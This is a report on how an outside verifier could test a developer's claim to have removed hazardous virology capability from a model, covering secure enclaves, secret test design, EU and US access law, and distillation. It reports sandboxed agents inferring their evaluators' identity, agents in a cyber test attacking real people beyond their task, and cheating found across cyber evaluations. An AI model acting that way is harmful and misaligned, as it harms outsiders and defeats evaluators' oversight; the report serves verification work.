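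The verifier would notice a slowdown of more than 38%, because reading activations takes 3.5 times as long as normal use even without an enclave, and 4.9 times as long with one. A test that would normally run for 10 hours would take about 49. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off replay only for the layers under examination, which should recover some of the time. Tinfoil has an interest in making enclaves look practical, and these figures come from one set of measurements, but the delay is short enough that it gives Tarn no good reason to refuse.

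### What an enclave can't show

An enclave can show that an agreed program ran on certain weights, but not that customers get the same weights. Tarn could submit a weaker model, and the enclave would accurately report its low score. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers have a commercial reason to swap versions, since the version that does best in an audit may not sell best.

The verifier should therefore have the test program include the fingerprint of the weights in the results, and check that fingerprint the same way it checks the final weights in a training transcript.

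For a model behind an interface, that check relies on attestation from the servers that answer customers. Such attestation is already possible. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs language models in enclaves and publishes a list of the approved versions of the model, its software and its system prompt. If Tarn ran its public service this way, the verifier could check that the weights it had tested were on the list.

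Running a test in an enclave also doesn't fix flawed questions. On WMDP-Bio, for example, the longest answer is too often the right one, and a test with that flaw gives misleading results even if the enclave works perfectly. Secrecy makes such flaws harder to find because fewer people read the questions.

Tests that let Tarn-1 search the web are hard to run in an enclave, because the model's searches send parts of the question to a search company. The verifier can instead put a fixed collection of web pages inside the enclave. Tarn-1 then has less to search than an attacker would have, so the result may understate the help it could give.

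### Keeping the test material contained

The verifier's own computers can also leak information, and the model under test may be the cause. In April 2026, AISI reported on an AI agent it had placed in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running programs safely. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. If such an agent's model had been running on a developer's servers, all of this information would have passed through them.

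A more serious failure came in August, when AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes before restarting them:

- tighter controls on internet access
- monitoring of tests while they run
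- a review of how it designs tests and their environments

By 1 October it had made all three, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The incident involved attacks on outsiders rather than stolen questions, but the same controls protect against both, because an agent that can reach a stranger's computer can also send test material there.

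The verifier should sort its material by how much harm it could do. A list of subjects is usually harmless. Questions are more sensitive, and worked solutions and the text for relearning tests are the most dangerous. The verifier should store solutions separately from questions, give each person access only to material on the subjects they work on, and record every use. The tested model's answers need the same protection as the solutions, because a correct answer from Tarn-1 is as useful to an attacker as one from a virologist. If a test runs in an enclave and a program can grade the answers reliably, the verifier may not need to take any answers out of the enclave.

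### Trusting a score without seeing the questions

Suppose the verifier announces that Tarn-1 scored 27% on a secret virology test. Outsiders can't tell from the score whether the questions were any good, whether Tarn had seen them, or whether the verifier graded the answers correctly. The verifier can provide evidence on each point without publishing any of the questions.

The tester can start by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the full set of questions and answers before the test. An authorised reviewer can later check the set against the commitment, so the tester can't quietly drop questions after seeing the score.

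To show that the questions measure virology knowledge, the verifier should publish scores for experts and for open models on the same test. EleutherAI's filtered and unfiltered models make a good pair. If the unfiltered one does clearly better, the test measures knowledge that the filter removed. If both score 25%, the questions may be too hard for models of that size, and the verifier will need a stronger model for comparison.

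The verifier can check whether Tarn prepared for the test by holding some questions back. Before the first test, it divides its questions at random into two halves. It uses one half in that test and both in the next. If Tarn-1 then scores 28% on 300 old questions and 40% on 300 new ones, the gap is about three times its standard error, and a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 500 tests. Tarn has probably trained on the old questions or their subjects, perhaps by accident. Testing in an enclave keeps questions secret for longer, but it is still worth holding some back in case the enclave fails.

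A second cleared body, such as another country's safety institute, can check the verifier's work. It should read a random sample of questions and regrade a random sample of answers without seeing the original grades. If it disagrees with 6 of 200 grades, the error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 6%. The second body should have its own virologists, since two institutes that rely on the same expert could make the same mistake.

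The verifier also needs to tell readers who can't see the transcripts how many attempts it discarded for cheating and how much computation it allowed. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. It has also found that allowing agents more computation changes their measured capability.

| Material | Public | Tarn | Second cleared body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for broad subjects, with error rates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
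| Number of questions, computing limits, discarded attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scores of experts and comparison models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retired questions | Only harmless ones | A sample | Yes |
| Current questions, solutions and transcripts | No | No | Yes |

The subjects need to be broad for statistical reasons as well as for security. A model that guesses on 50 four-option questions will usually score between 13% and 37%. With 400 questions per subject, the range narrows to about 21% to 29%. Reporting scores for many small subjects would therefore reveal more to an attacker while giving everyone else little information.

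Tarn will object if it fails a test it can't read. Its virologists can judge the questions' general standard from the sample of retired ones and send specific complaints to the second body, which can check whether the current questions have the same faults. If the second body upholds a complaint, the verifier should remove the faulty questions from the scores of every model it has tested, including the comparison models, and publish the old and new scores together.

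## Obtaining access through law or agreement

Even a verifier with well-planned tests may get no access, because Tarn is free to refuse in most places. Of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, only the EU has a law that lets officials demand a general-purpose model's weights for testing. The main arrangements in early December 2026 were as follows:

| Arrangement | Who can demand access | Trigger | Penalty for refusing | Training data, filter and earlier checkpoints |
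|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Too little information from the developer, or a possible systemic risk | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | A description of the filter, yes; the data and checkpoints are open to dispute |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | None | None, though false or missing documents carry fines | No |
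| White House accord | Nobody; each company hires its own auditor | A deadline of December 31, 2026 for hiring | None | Only if the auditor's contract covers them |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nobody; the institute asks | None | None | Only if the developer agrees |

### The European Union

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may turn to its formal powers if those fail. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request documents and information, and under Article 92 it can examine the model itself. Under Article 93 it can tell the developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. It can also fine developers under Article 101, including for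 withholding access or supplying false information.

Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model if the developer's answers under Article 91 were not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act. It can also do so to investigate a possible systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Office must first consult a board of member states, and when it requests access it must state its reasons, a deadline and the possible fines.

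Both grounds could apply to Tarn-1. It has 1 trillion weights and was trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, which took about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ and requires developers of such models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If Tarn relies on its filter to do this, the Office can check the filter when it checks compliance. Tarn could not claim the longer deadline of August 2027, which applies only to models on the market before August 2025.

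A fine of 3% of turnover is €15 million for a developer with a turnover of €500 million, and €300 million for one with €10 billion. Few companies would pay €300 million to keep a verifier out.

#### What the Commission can ask to see

The Commission spelled out the kinds of access in Article 2 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted in July.

| Access listed in Article 2 | Use in checking Tarn-1 |
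|---|---|
| Programming interfaces | Capability tests |
| Internal access, up to the level of Tarn's own employees | Versions and tools that customers never get, such as a model without refusal training |
| Source code | Reading the code that runs the model, and perhaps the filter's |
| Weights | Relearning tests, and a fingerprint to compare with other copies |
| The infrastructure that hosts the model | Checking that customers get the weights the verifier tested |
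| Inspecting and changing the system's state while it runs | Reading and altering internal activations |

The list is broader than anything outside evaluators have had from a frontier developer by agreement. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, which would prevent Tarn from formally complying while making the tests extremely slow. Tarn must ensure that no technical or other restriction materially impedes the evaluation. Safeguards that block every virology question would be such a restriction, so the Commission has a good basis for insisting that Tarn turn them off.

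Another paragraph of Article 2 helps keep test questions secret. The Commission can require a developer to disable logging of the Commission's work to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Running the tests in a secure enclave as well would protect the questions if Tarn's engineers left some logging on by mistake.

#### Whether information requests reach the training data

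Article 2's list does not include training data. The Commission could argue that the list is only illustrative, and that employee-level access includes the training files because some of Tarn's employees can open them. Tarn would answer that Article 92 concerns access to "the general-purpose AI model", that a model is distinct from the text it was trained on, and that an implementing regulation cannot widen a power in the Act. Tarn's argument looks stronger, though the regulation is too new for courts to have settled this.

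Article 91 closes part of the gap by letting the Commission request the technical documentation that developers must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under Annex XI of the Act, the documentation must include the type and origin of the training data, the number of data points, how the developer obtained and selected them, and curation methods such as filtering. So Tarn would have to describe its filter. The Commission could then ask about thresholds, rejection counts and any dataset that skipped the filter.

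That is good evidence for the process statement. The data statement is harder to verify, because a description of 10 billion documents cannot show how many of them are hazardous. The Commission could try to demand the whole collection as "information", but it would have to justify needing all of it and then guard a copy. A narrower request is more likely to succeed, such as asking Tarn to run the verifier's classifier and report the counts, or to hand over a random sample of the documents it kept. Tarn might object that it does not have to create new information for an investigator. But the request would take little work to meet, and a refusal would give the Office a reason to move on to Article 92.

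The Commission can't insist on a clean room, because Articles 91 to 93 don't let it enter a developer's premises, although it has that power over very large online platforms under the Digital Services Act. It would therefore depend on Tarn to draw the sample. The maximum fine for a false answer is the same as for a refusal. This gives Tarn a strong reason to check its work, but it deters deception only if someone is likely to find out.

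A pre-removal checkpoint is easier to obtain than the data. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after its main pretraining run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. On that reading, a checkpoint from just before unlearning is an earlier state of "the model concerned", and Article 92 covers it. It is more doubtful that Article 92 covers a matched baseline, because the baseline comes from a separate pretraining run. The Commission can't obtain either one if Tarn has already deleted the files, and nothing in Article 2 requires Tarn to keep them. However, the Commission can make a developer's voluntary commitments binding under Article 93. If Tarn offers to reduce a systemic risk by unlearning, the Office should ask it to commit to keeping the earlier checkpoint as part of that offer.

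#### Who does the work, and what Tarn gets to see

Only the Commission can use these powers, but it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Before appointing one, it must consider any contract the expert has had with any AI developer in at least the past 12 months. Most experienced evaluators have such contracts. The rule does not bar them outright, but that does not settle whether they are independent enough.

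If the Commission moves towards a fine, Tarn gets to see the evidence. Outside lawyers and technical experts hired by Tarn can read the documents in the Commission's file without redactions, provided they do not share them, even with Tarn. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases, and its own internal documents are exempt. A verifier whose secret questions support the case should expect an argument about whether Tarn's experts may read them. It would be sensible to set aside a batch of questions for use as evidence and keep the rest out of the file.

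Two further rules are useful for dealing with removal claims. The Commission can reopen a closed case if its decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, so it could reopen the case of a developer that passed by submitting a false dataset inventory. In urgent cases, it can also keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if initial evidence suggests that the developer has broken the Act.

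### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish information. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so Tarn-1 would fall below the threshold unless post-training added a great deal of computation. A covered developer with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

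The law gives no one the right to query a model with its safeguards off or to inspect a filter or dataset. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years.

SB 53 is more useful against false claims. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless they spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds. The ban would cover the claim "Tarn-1 cannot help anyone make a biological weapon" if it were false. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, and could obtain the training data through ordinary discovery in such a lawsuit, as plaintiffs have in the copyright cases. The law may therefore provide access to the data, but only after something has gone wrong.

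*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the thinking behind California's SB 53. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain ways to verify their claims. The aim is to produce evidence for later laws without fixing rules too early. For claims that a capability has been removed, California has developed the trust part of this approach much further than the verification part. Singer and colleagues write that the state will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

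New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws that follow the same approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, describes the common ground of all three states' laws as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Another California law, AB 2013, is more relevant to the filter. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, including whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data and why. Tarn could comply with one sentence about filtering, but that sentence would be public, and a verifier could hold Tarn to it.

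### The White House accord

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities* with President Trump. Two months later, they agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

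The deadlines have no legal basis beyond the companies' promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The companies set no date for finishing the audits, so a company that hires an auditor on December 31 will have met its deadline even if the auditor never examines a training file.

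Federal officials have more influence over developers than the accord suggests. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and opened it to everyone only after the administration agreed. The administration also banned exports of an earlier generation of Anthropic's Mythos models because it was concerned that users could get around the safeguards. It had lifted its export controls by June 30, 2026, according to Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). Export controls do have legal force, and officials could in principle require proof of removal before lifting them, but there is no sign that they have done so.

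A June executive order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary. The White House finalised it in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers anything besides the finished model.

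### Bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals before Congress in early December 2026, none of which was law at the time. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. A House draft from June could have overridden the frontier AI laws of California and other states, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

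| Proposal | Who would test models | Main power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding safety standards, civil penalties and emergency orders to halt a model | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Announced December 3 by Senator Adam Schiff |
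| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Blocking dangerous models, with no binding federal standards | Revised version from Representative Lori Trahan |

The SAFE AI Act would help a verifier most, because its evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally. An evaluator already on site when a developer runs its unlearning step could ask for the earlier checkpoint the same day. But most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. In their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, but they do not mention a right to inspect training data.

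Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary would have licensed the verification organisations and had 180 days to write the rules for them (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Whether a licensed verifier could see a filter or a sample of the data would largely depend on those rules. People who want the rules to cover removal claims would need to say so during the consultation, well before any dispute with a developer.

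Only one of these, an older bill proposed in 2025, names training data. It would have required developers of the largest models to hand over code, training data, weights and other technical material on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers that did not comply could not have deployed their models or published the weights. "Other technical material" could easily cover a filter's logs or an earlier checkpoint, so a legislature can grant the missing power in one sentence.

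Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so any of these proposals that has not passed by January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### The United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute has tested more frontier models before release than most evaluators, but only when developers invited it to. It is a directorate of a government department and has no statutory right of access to models. Developers' invitations faltered in September 2026.

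Early that month, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute and that only American organisations had vetted the model. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra model at about the same time, so it had not lost access altogether. The British government replied only that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and others.

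On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to withhold the new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico). A senior US official explained that "they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) adds that officials wanted to make sure American systems were safe before partners got the models.

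By October 11, the administration had reversed the request, and developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Although the episode was short, Tarn's verifier should take it seriously, because it shows that a voluntary arrangement can fail when a third party objects, even if both parties still want it. A British statute would help only partly. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but an American developer under orders from its own government might then leave the British market.

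Some protection is available without a statute. If Tarn has already committed to its data and checkpoints, and a custodian holds the pre-removal checkpoint, a delay of a few weeks does little harm because the verifier can run the same tests later on the same files. Without those steps, the institute could test only the public product, with its safeguards in place.

### Objections to compulsory access

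Developers object to forced access on several grounds, and some of the objections are better than others.

A regulator that collects trade secrets from every developer could leak one company's methods to its rivals. The EU rules offer reasonable protection by requiring experts to keep what they see confidential and secure, and by letting a developer object to an expert who does not meet the AI Act's criteria. This protection is weaker if an expert later goes to work for a competitor, but a verifier can reduce that risk by taking away only counts and scores.

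**Security.** Every new copy of the weights gives thieves another target, but the Commission can test a model on the developer's own machines without making a copy. Disabled logging is a harder problem. Companies also use logs to detect intruders, so someone who stole a verifier's password could go unnoticed. The verifier could keep its own logs with a third party that would open them only after a suspected breach.

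This objection is also in some tension with the claim being tested. If Tarn says that Tarn-1 is too dangerous for a safety institute to hold, it should explain which danger remains after the removal. The objection is much stronger for the pre-removal checkpoint.

**Cost.** Industry critics of a bipartisan House bill complained of its "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. At $3 per processor hour, running the verifier's classifier over Tarn's whole collection would cost about $6,000, while re-running 3% of a $100 million training run would cost $3 million. The bill's penalty was $1 million per violation, so a developer could save money by refusing the re-run and paying the fine once. To prevent this, a law needs to count each day of refusal as a separate violation or tie the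 fine to turnover, as the EU does.

**Compelled disclosure.** In the United States, developers can argue that forcing them to reveal secrets takes their property without compensation, and that forcing them to publish violates their freedom of speech. xAI made both arguments when it sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide safety data, the Supreme Court held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing trade secrets it had promised to protect. But it rejected the claim for data that Monsanto had submitted knowing the disclosure rules, in return for permission to sell its products. A law that made access a condition of release and kept the results confidential would therefore probably withstand the property argument. The speech argument is also weaker when a regulator reads the files privately than when a company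 has to publish them.

Perhaps the most serious objection, though more practical than legal, is that a developer has a reason to keep less if officials can demand whatever it has kept. Tarn could delete its checkpoints, discard the filter's logs and never train a matched baseline. A right of access without a duty to preserve records could leave verifiers worse off than they are now, so any statute that creates the right should also impose the duty.

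Supporters of voluntary measures also think it is too early to set fixed rules. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the White House accord a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves questions open. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups take the opposing view, arguing that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as companies allow and that audits must be mandatory and independent. The evidence on removal claims favours ARI, because years of voluntary testing have given outsiders a good deal of access to finished models but almost none to training data.

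### What agreements can secure without a statute

A contract can secure anything that Tarn is willing to sign, including access that no current law provides. The companies that hire auditors under the White House accord have to write such contracts anyway. A contract that covers a removal claim should include at least these terms:

- the access package, with dates, and a named person outside both organisations who settles disputes
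- preservation of every dataset, filter log and checkpoint until an agreed date
- payment that doesn't depend on the result
- the auditor's right to publish its finding and a list of refused requests, after Tarn has had a short period to point out secrets and hazards
- a promise that Tarn will publicly withdraw the removal claim if it refuses access that the contract covers

The last term matters because ordinary remedies work badly here. If Tarn breaks the contract, a court might award the auditor its lost fees, but the public would still learn nothing about the model. Requiring Tarn to withdraw its claim makes Tarn bear the consequences of refusing access. The weakness of any contract is that Tarn can decline to sign it or choose an auditor that asks for less.

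Government buyers have more bargaining power. A health ministry that wants Tarn-1 for its laboratories could require verification of the virology claim before it pays, and the right to repeat the tests on later versions. In the United States, putting the claim into the contract also brings it under the False Claims Act. A contractor that knowingly lies to get paid can owe three times the government's losses, and an employee who exposes the lie can receive a share. That gives Tarn's staff, who know what went into the training data, a reason to report a false claim. But a buyer's terms cover only what it buys, so if the ministry gets a special version of the model, its tests may reveal little about the public one.

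A verifier's most useful leverage is the developer's wish to relax its safeguards. When Anthropic chose Sonnet 5's safeguards and OpenAI skipped new worst-case tests for gpt-oss-safeguard, each company judged its own claim. A developer could instead commit to keeping its full safeguards until an outside verifier has confirmed that the hazardous capabilities have been removed. Refusing access would then prevent the developer from relaxing its safeguards, and the verifier would no longer have to argue for access before starting work.

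Tarn could make this promise in its published safety framework. If Tarn is a large developer covered by SB 53, the promise would have legal force, because California can fine a company for failing to follow its own framework. Tarn could later drop the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. An insurer could impose a similar condition, and so could a cloud provider for the models it hosts.

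The condition has to apply before a developer publishes the weights, because no contract or regulator can put the safeguards back afterwards.

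## Keeping the finding valid when the model changes

The verifier's test results cover one set of weights running with particular settings, but Tarn can change the product its customers use at any time without renaming it. It can train the model further, connect it to a search engine, loosen a classifier or send some requests to a cheaper model.

Even an honest developer may not notice that its product has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's servers in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone caught them. At their peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The verifier should therefore attach its finding to a fingerprint of the weights, a record of the system prompt, tools and safeguards, and a date.

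### The early checkpoints of Opus 5

The tested version can differ from the product even on release day. Anthropic gave AISI early checkpoints of Claude Opus 5 before releasing it, and printed AISI's findings word for word in the system card. AISI used three *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an AI agent must carry out a whole attack, and allowed 100 million tokens per attempt.

Opus 5 completed the attack on "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network, in 8 of 10 attempts. "Doing Life" is a similar network with basic defences, such as anti-virus software on every machine, and no model had solved it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but on average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. It did not solve "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system, where its best attempts captured 3 of 5 flags. Only Mythos Preview had solved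 Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI judged all three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks from the inside, although Opus 5 did much worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits in Anthropic's own tests. These results can both be right, because AISI's test networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an agent can make substantial progress without writing new exploits. The networks also have no human defenders to act on the alarms.

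Checkpoints of the same model can differ substantially in capability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to solve Cooling Tower. The earlier checkpoint solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, a gap that size would arise by chance more than a third of the time if the two were equally capable, but the Cooling Tower result also suggests that the newer checkpoint is more capable. AISI notes that later versions of the same model can noticeably change its estimates of what leading models can do.

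To carry AISI's results over to the released Opus 5, Anthropic would have to identify the tested and released checkpoints by fingerprint and list everything it trained the model on in between. AISI would then need to run a bridging test on both, with the same tools, token budget and safeguard settings. With 400 short tasks on each checkpoint, a gap in success rate of more than about 7 percentage points would be unlikely to come from chance. Repeating ten attempts on a range would not be enough, because 8 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from 44% to 97%.

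Anthropic is confident that its jailbreak tests on an earlier checkpoint represent the final model, because its safeguards "generally operate equivalently across model snapshots". That is plausible for a classifier that runs as a separate model, but less obvious for the first stage of Opus 5's cyber safeguards, which is a probe that reads the model's own activations. Further training can shift those activations.

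The released model also has different restrictions for different users. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which removes blocks on work such as hunting for bugs. Business customers can apply to have blocks removed for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). A test with every safeguard off would cover everyone who uses the same weights, including these users, whom a test of the ordinary product would miss.

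### Which changes undo which statements

After the release, the verifier has to decide how much of its work each change to the model invalidates. The table uses the five statements from Tarn's removal claim.

| Change | Statements that lose their support | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn trains the model further | All five | Inspection of the new data, capability tests, and a relearning test |
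| A customer fine-tunes the model | Capability, durability and identity, for that variant | Capability tests on a sample of variants |
| Tarn distils a new model from an unfiltered one | All five | Capability and relearning tests on the new model, and a check of the teacher |
| Tarn adds synthetic data | All five | Inspection of the data and its source, then capability tests |
| Someone merges the model with another | All five | Everything, as for a new model |
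| Tarn adds a search tool | Capability | Capability tests with the tool switched on |
| Tarn builds a larger successor with the same filter | All five | Everything except tests of the filter's code, if the code and threshold are unchanged |

The effect of further training depends on how Tarn removed the capability. If Tarn used unlearning, the verifier should repeat the capability tests after any further training, because even training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking in EleutherAI's experiments. If Tarn filtered the training data and the new data went through the same filter, checking a sample of the new data and running a short capability test will usually be enough.

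When thousands of customers fine-tune a model, nobody can test every variant, but the verifier can use the relearning test to set a limit on fine-tuning. If Tarn-1 needed 100 million tokens of virology text to reach the agreed mark, Tarn could cap each customer at 10 million tokens and screen the files for virology. The finding could then cover all variants made within those limits, and the verifier would test a random sample of them.

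Merging requires no training. The simplest method averages the weights of two models with the same design, so merging Tarn-1 with an unfiltered sibling may restore some virology knowledge within minutes. Adding a search tool is easier to miss, because the weights and their fingerprint stay the same while the product can do more.

A larger successor takes the most work to recheck. Suppose Tarn-2 trains on 30 billion documents instead of 10 billion, and the filter misses the same share of hazardous ones. The limit of 1 in 100,000 now allows 300,000 hazardous documents, and a larger model may also infer more from harmless biology. Capability can jump even when the developer's process stays the same, as happened between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The verifier can reuse its measurement of the filter's catch rate only if the new documents resemble the old ones.

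### What passes from one model to another

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It can give the student knowledge that nobody would find by reading the training data.

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers acquired the trait. According to Nature Asia, the traits were simple and the mechanism remains unclear.

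Removal claims are about knowledge, and Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested its transfer more directly in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They fine-tuned teachers on exam questions, had them write number sequences, and trained students on those sequences. The students gained about 3 percentage points on average on a graduate-level science test, but much of that gain may be unrelated to the exam. One small student gained 3.5 points from the exam-trained teacher's numbers and 2.0 points from those of a teacher that had never trained on the exam, a difference of three questions on the 198-question test.

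The evidence was stronger on a school science test, where the same student scored 8.9 points higher when taught by the exam-trained teacher than by the ordinary one. Two students from another model family gained almost nothing on that test. Ordinary written answers generally transferred more knowledge than numbers did.

The relationship between teacher and student matters too. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) passed on animal preferences through number sequences. When teacher and student came from the same model, the student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student in 97% of runs, with a typical rise of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, the student's preference exceeded all the others in only 19% of runs, and the typical rise was under 1 point.

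An unlearned model and its pre-removal checkpoint are about as closely related as two models can be, so Tarn should not use the earlier checkpoint to write training data for the later model, even on harmless subjects. This is a precaution, since none of these experiments tested hazardous skills, and the models in Tang and colleagues' main experiments had only 160 million weights.

Distillation can also transfer unsafe behaviour, according to *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026). In one setting, training on a teacher model's filtered data raised the student's rate of unsafe behaviour by 34 percentage points, though results varied widely between runs. The paper recommends testing both teacher and student, and recording which model a system was distilled from. The two models need not belong to the same developer. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026),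 in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless-looking answers can raise the open model's hazardous capability.

Distillation can also make a removal more durable. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained models with 100 million weights on English and Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. They trained one model to imitate another that had never seen Korean, until the two gave nearly identical outputs. It still relearned Korean quickly. A new model that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen it.

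Students distilled from ordinary unlearned models also resisted relearning much better than their teachers did. Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues developed a less demanding version that partly scrambles the unlearned model's weights with noise and then repairs the damage by distillation. At its strongest setting, it matched the durability of perfect filtering with 60–80% of the computation.

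These results are consistent with each other if a student learns mainly from what affects its teacher's outputs. Exam knowledge changes many of a teacher's predictions, while well-suppressed knowledge has little effect on them. A verifier therefore can't rule out that synthetic data will pass on a hazardous capability just by reading it. The verifier has to ask which model wrote the data and also test the student.

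### Checking that customers get the tested model

Fingerprints are enough for published weights, and attestation is the strongest check on a model behind an interface. Without attestation, the verifier has to judge from the model's answers, and there are several ways to do that.

A verifier with a trusted copy of the weights can check whether the provider is running the same model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does this by replaying an answer on the trusted copy with the provider's random seed. If the provider is honest, more than 98% of tokens match, so systematic mismatches reveal a different model. The method needs the provider's cooperation over the seed, unless the verifier can turn the randomness off.

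*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that uses only the returned text. The test scores how improbable each answer is under the trusted copy, adjusts for differences that affect the whole batch, such as a provider's randomness setting, and counts the answers that remain very improbable.

A verifier without access to the weights can record the model's answers while it knows which version is running, then compare later answers with that record. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) set out the general method, which tests whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses five fixed prompts and 50 answers to each.

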